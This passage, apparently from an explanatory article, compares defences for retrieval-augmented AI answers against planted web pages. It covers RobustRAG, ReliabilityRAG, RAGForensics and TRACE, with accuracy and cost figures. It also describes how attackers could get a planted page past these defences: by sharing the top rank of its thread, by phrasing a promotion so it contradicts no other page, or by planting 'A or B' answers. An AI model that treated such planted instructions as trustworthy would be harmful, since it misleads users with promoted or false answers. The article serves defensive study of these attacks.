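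They acknowledge this limit and don't try to certify such questions. They argue that even a human couldn't answer correctly from the pages alone if useful honest pages don't outnumber the planted ones. A designer could require at least three votes before the system answers. This would block the supplement seller, but it would also block the manufacturer's manual that is the only source on how to bleed an old boiler.

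### Adding the search engine's ranking

RobustRAG gives the tenth result the same weight as the first. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue that this ignores useful information, because search companies have spent more than two decades making high positions hard to manipulate. Their defence, designed for web search, uses each page's rank as a sign of its reliability.

ReliabilityRAG also starts by having the model answer from each page separately, and it drops the pages that yield no answer. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, which means up to 45 pairs for ten pages. The system looks for the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked pages. The larger model then writes the final answer from the full text of the chosen pages, which gives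 it more information than RobustRAG's keywords.

In the voting example, the seven A pages would form the largest group. If the attacker replaces two of them, the result is two groups of five, and the tie goes to the group that includes the top result. The attacker therefore wins if a planted page ranks first.

Shen and colleagues prove that if the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and fewer than half the pages are planted, the largest group consists of exactly the honest pages. They also prove that with an imperfect checker, the chance that a planted page gets into the chosen group shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows, assuming that at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the checker's error rates stay below certain limits. This second result applies only once the number of pages is "large enough", so it doesn't give a figure for ten pages.

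The limits on the checker's errors are strict. Its rate of wrongly finding a contradiction between two honest pages must be below 1/(2m), where m is the number of honest pages. That is about 6% for eight honest pages and about 1% for 40, so the checker must become more accurate as the system retrieves more pages. The checker that Shen and colleagues used scored about 91% on a standard test of such judgements and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests used other kinds of text, so they don't show whether the checker meets the limits on search answers.

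The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions when an attacker puts instructions to the model on one of ten pages.

| Defence | No attack | First page planted | Tenth page planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack. Its advantage over RobustRAG was larger for biographies, where it scored 80.1 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false claims.

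One of their side tests raises doubts about how much the contradiction checks contribute. With Mistral 7B, they reversed each of the checker's verdicts with a probability of one half, making the verdicts random. Accuracy on questions about recent news was still 51% with the tenth page planted, compared with 60% with the working checker and 12% with no defence. Much of the protection in that test therefore came from something other than the verdicts, probably because the model read fewer pages in its final step and often missed the planted one.

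### When the top page is the planted one

For longer lists of results, Shen and colleagues have the model answer from 20 random pairs of pages and then look for the largest group of compatible answers. Each page is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. In a test with 50 pages and Mistral 7B, a planted page ended up among the chosen pages for 0.8% of questions when it was last in the list, 12.3% when it was in the middle and 61.4% when it was first. Accuracy was 71.8% with the planted page last and 55.2% with it first.

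This is a serious weakness against the attack that Zhang and colleagues studied, because a planted comment shares the rank of its thread. The defence would treat the comment as one of the most reliable texts available, although the rank reflects what other people wrote. Shen and colleagues' assumption is more realistic for a new website than for a comment on an old page. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank and date because attackers can manipulate both.

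Recommendations cause a second problem, because a planted recommendation doesn't have to contradict other pages. "Sol Azteca has great Mexican food" is compatible with praise for every other restaurant in Austin. Shen and colleagues assume that promoting a product will make a page's answer conflict with those from honest pages. This is plausible for a question such as which car sold best last year, but much less plausible when the user wants a list.

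They came close to testing this with an attack that told the model to answer "A or B", where A was correct and B was false. The checker rarely treats that as a contradiction of "A", and the planted top page got into the chosen group for 72.4% of questions instead of 61.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model often gave only A in its final answer. But these questions had only one right answer, which favoured dropping B. A request for good restaurants doesn't require the model to choose between the two, and a seller would benefit from being named alongside another option.

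### Tracing an answer to its sources

When someone reports a bad answer, the provider needs to know which page caused it, and the citations may not show that. RAGForensics, as described by Chen, Chen and colleagues, starts with the suspicious answer and uses a language model to look for the documents responsible. In the false cruise hotline case, a provider could use a method like this to find the pages with the number and keep them out of other answers. The method can't protect the first caller, and it depends on someone noticing that the answer is wrong.

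Chen, Chen and colleagues' own detector, TRACE, traces influence before the model answers. It measures how strongly each word in a retrieved document pushes the model towards starting a confident reply:

influence of a word = |gradient of log P("Yes, the answer is:")|

The gradient describes how much that probability would change if the word's embedding changed slightly. TRACE takes the most influential words from each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase comes up in several documents, TRACE repeats the calculation with that word or phrase as the expected reply. It raises an alarm if influential words also recur in this second calculation. These words often include the attacker's chosen answer.

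At a sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all the models and test sets. A stricter setting kept false alarms to about 8% of clean questions. A compromise setting detected 88% of attacks on average and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If one question in 10,000 were poisoned, the compromise setting would raise roughly 1,300 false alarms for every real attack, so a provider could use an alarm to trigger further checks but not to withhold an answer.

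TRACE raises more false alarms when genuine sources agree, because it detects several documents pushing the model the same way, and good evidence does that too. Chen, Chen and colleagues collected 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, and the false alarm rate on these was 39%. TRACE also can't detect a lone planted page in these settings, since it requires a phrase to recur in at least three documents.

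### What the defences cost to run

The developers measured costs on different models and computers, so the figures in the table give only a rough comparison.

| Defence | Extra computation | Cost when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking forums | None | Report grade falls from 4.30 to 4.26, and first-hand advice disappears |
| A model checks each page | 7–61% more model calls | Not measured by Zhang and colleagues |
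| TrustRAG | Not reported by Jung and colleagues | Accuracy falls from 29.1% to 5.8% on NeoQA |
| RobustRAG | 1.2 to 3.7 times the answering time | Small for short answers, larger for biographies |
| ReliabilityRAG | About 3.6 times the answering time for ten pages | Almost none with GPT-4o mini |
| TRACE | About 1 to 9 seconds per question | False alarms on 13% of questions |

RobustRAG puts only one page in each call to the model and can run the calls at the same time, so ten pages don't take ten times as long. ReliabilityRAG raised the median time with Mistral 7B from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds for ten pages, and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds for 50. Most of the added time was spent generating the separate answers, while the contradiction checks took a few hundredths of a second. Shen and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for the separate answers, though they warn that subtler attacks might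 get past it.

An extra half second could be a visible delay in an AI overview, though a user waiting minutes for a research report wouldn't notice it. The delay would also apply to every question, including the great majority that nobody has attacked. A provider could limit the slower defences to questions about health, money or purchases, where a wrong answer does the most damage. TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that rents a model from another provider usually couldn't run it. Such a company could use RobustRAG's keyword method, which needs only the model's written answers.

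Google's limits on user-generated content are a partial form of blocking, and OpenAI's research agent may use something similar. Google's description of how it checks the claims in its overviews does not specify whether the company counts pages separately, as RobustRAG does, or gives more weight to higher-ranked ones.
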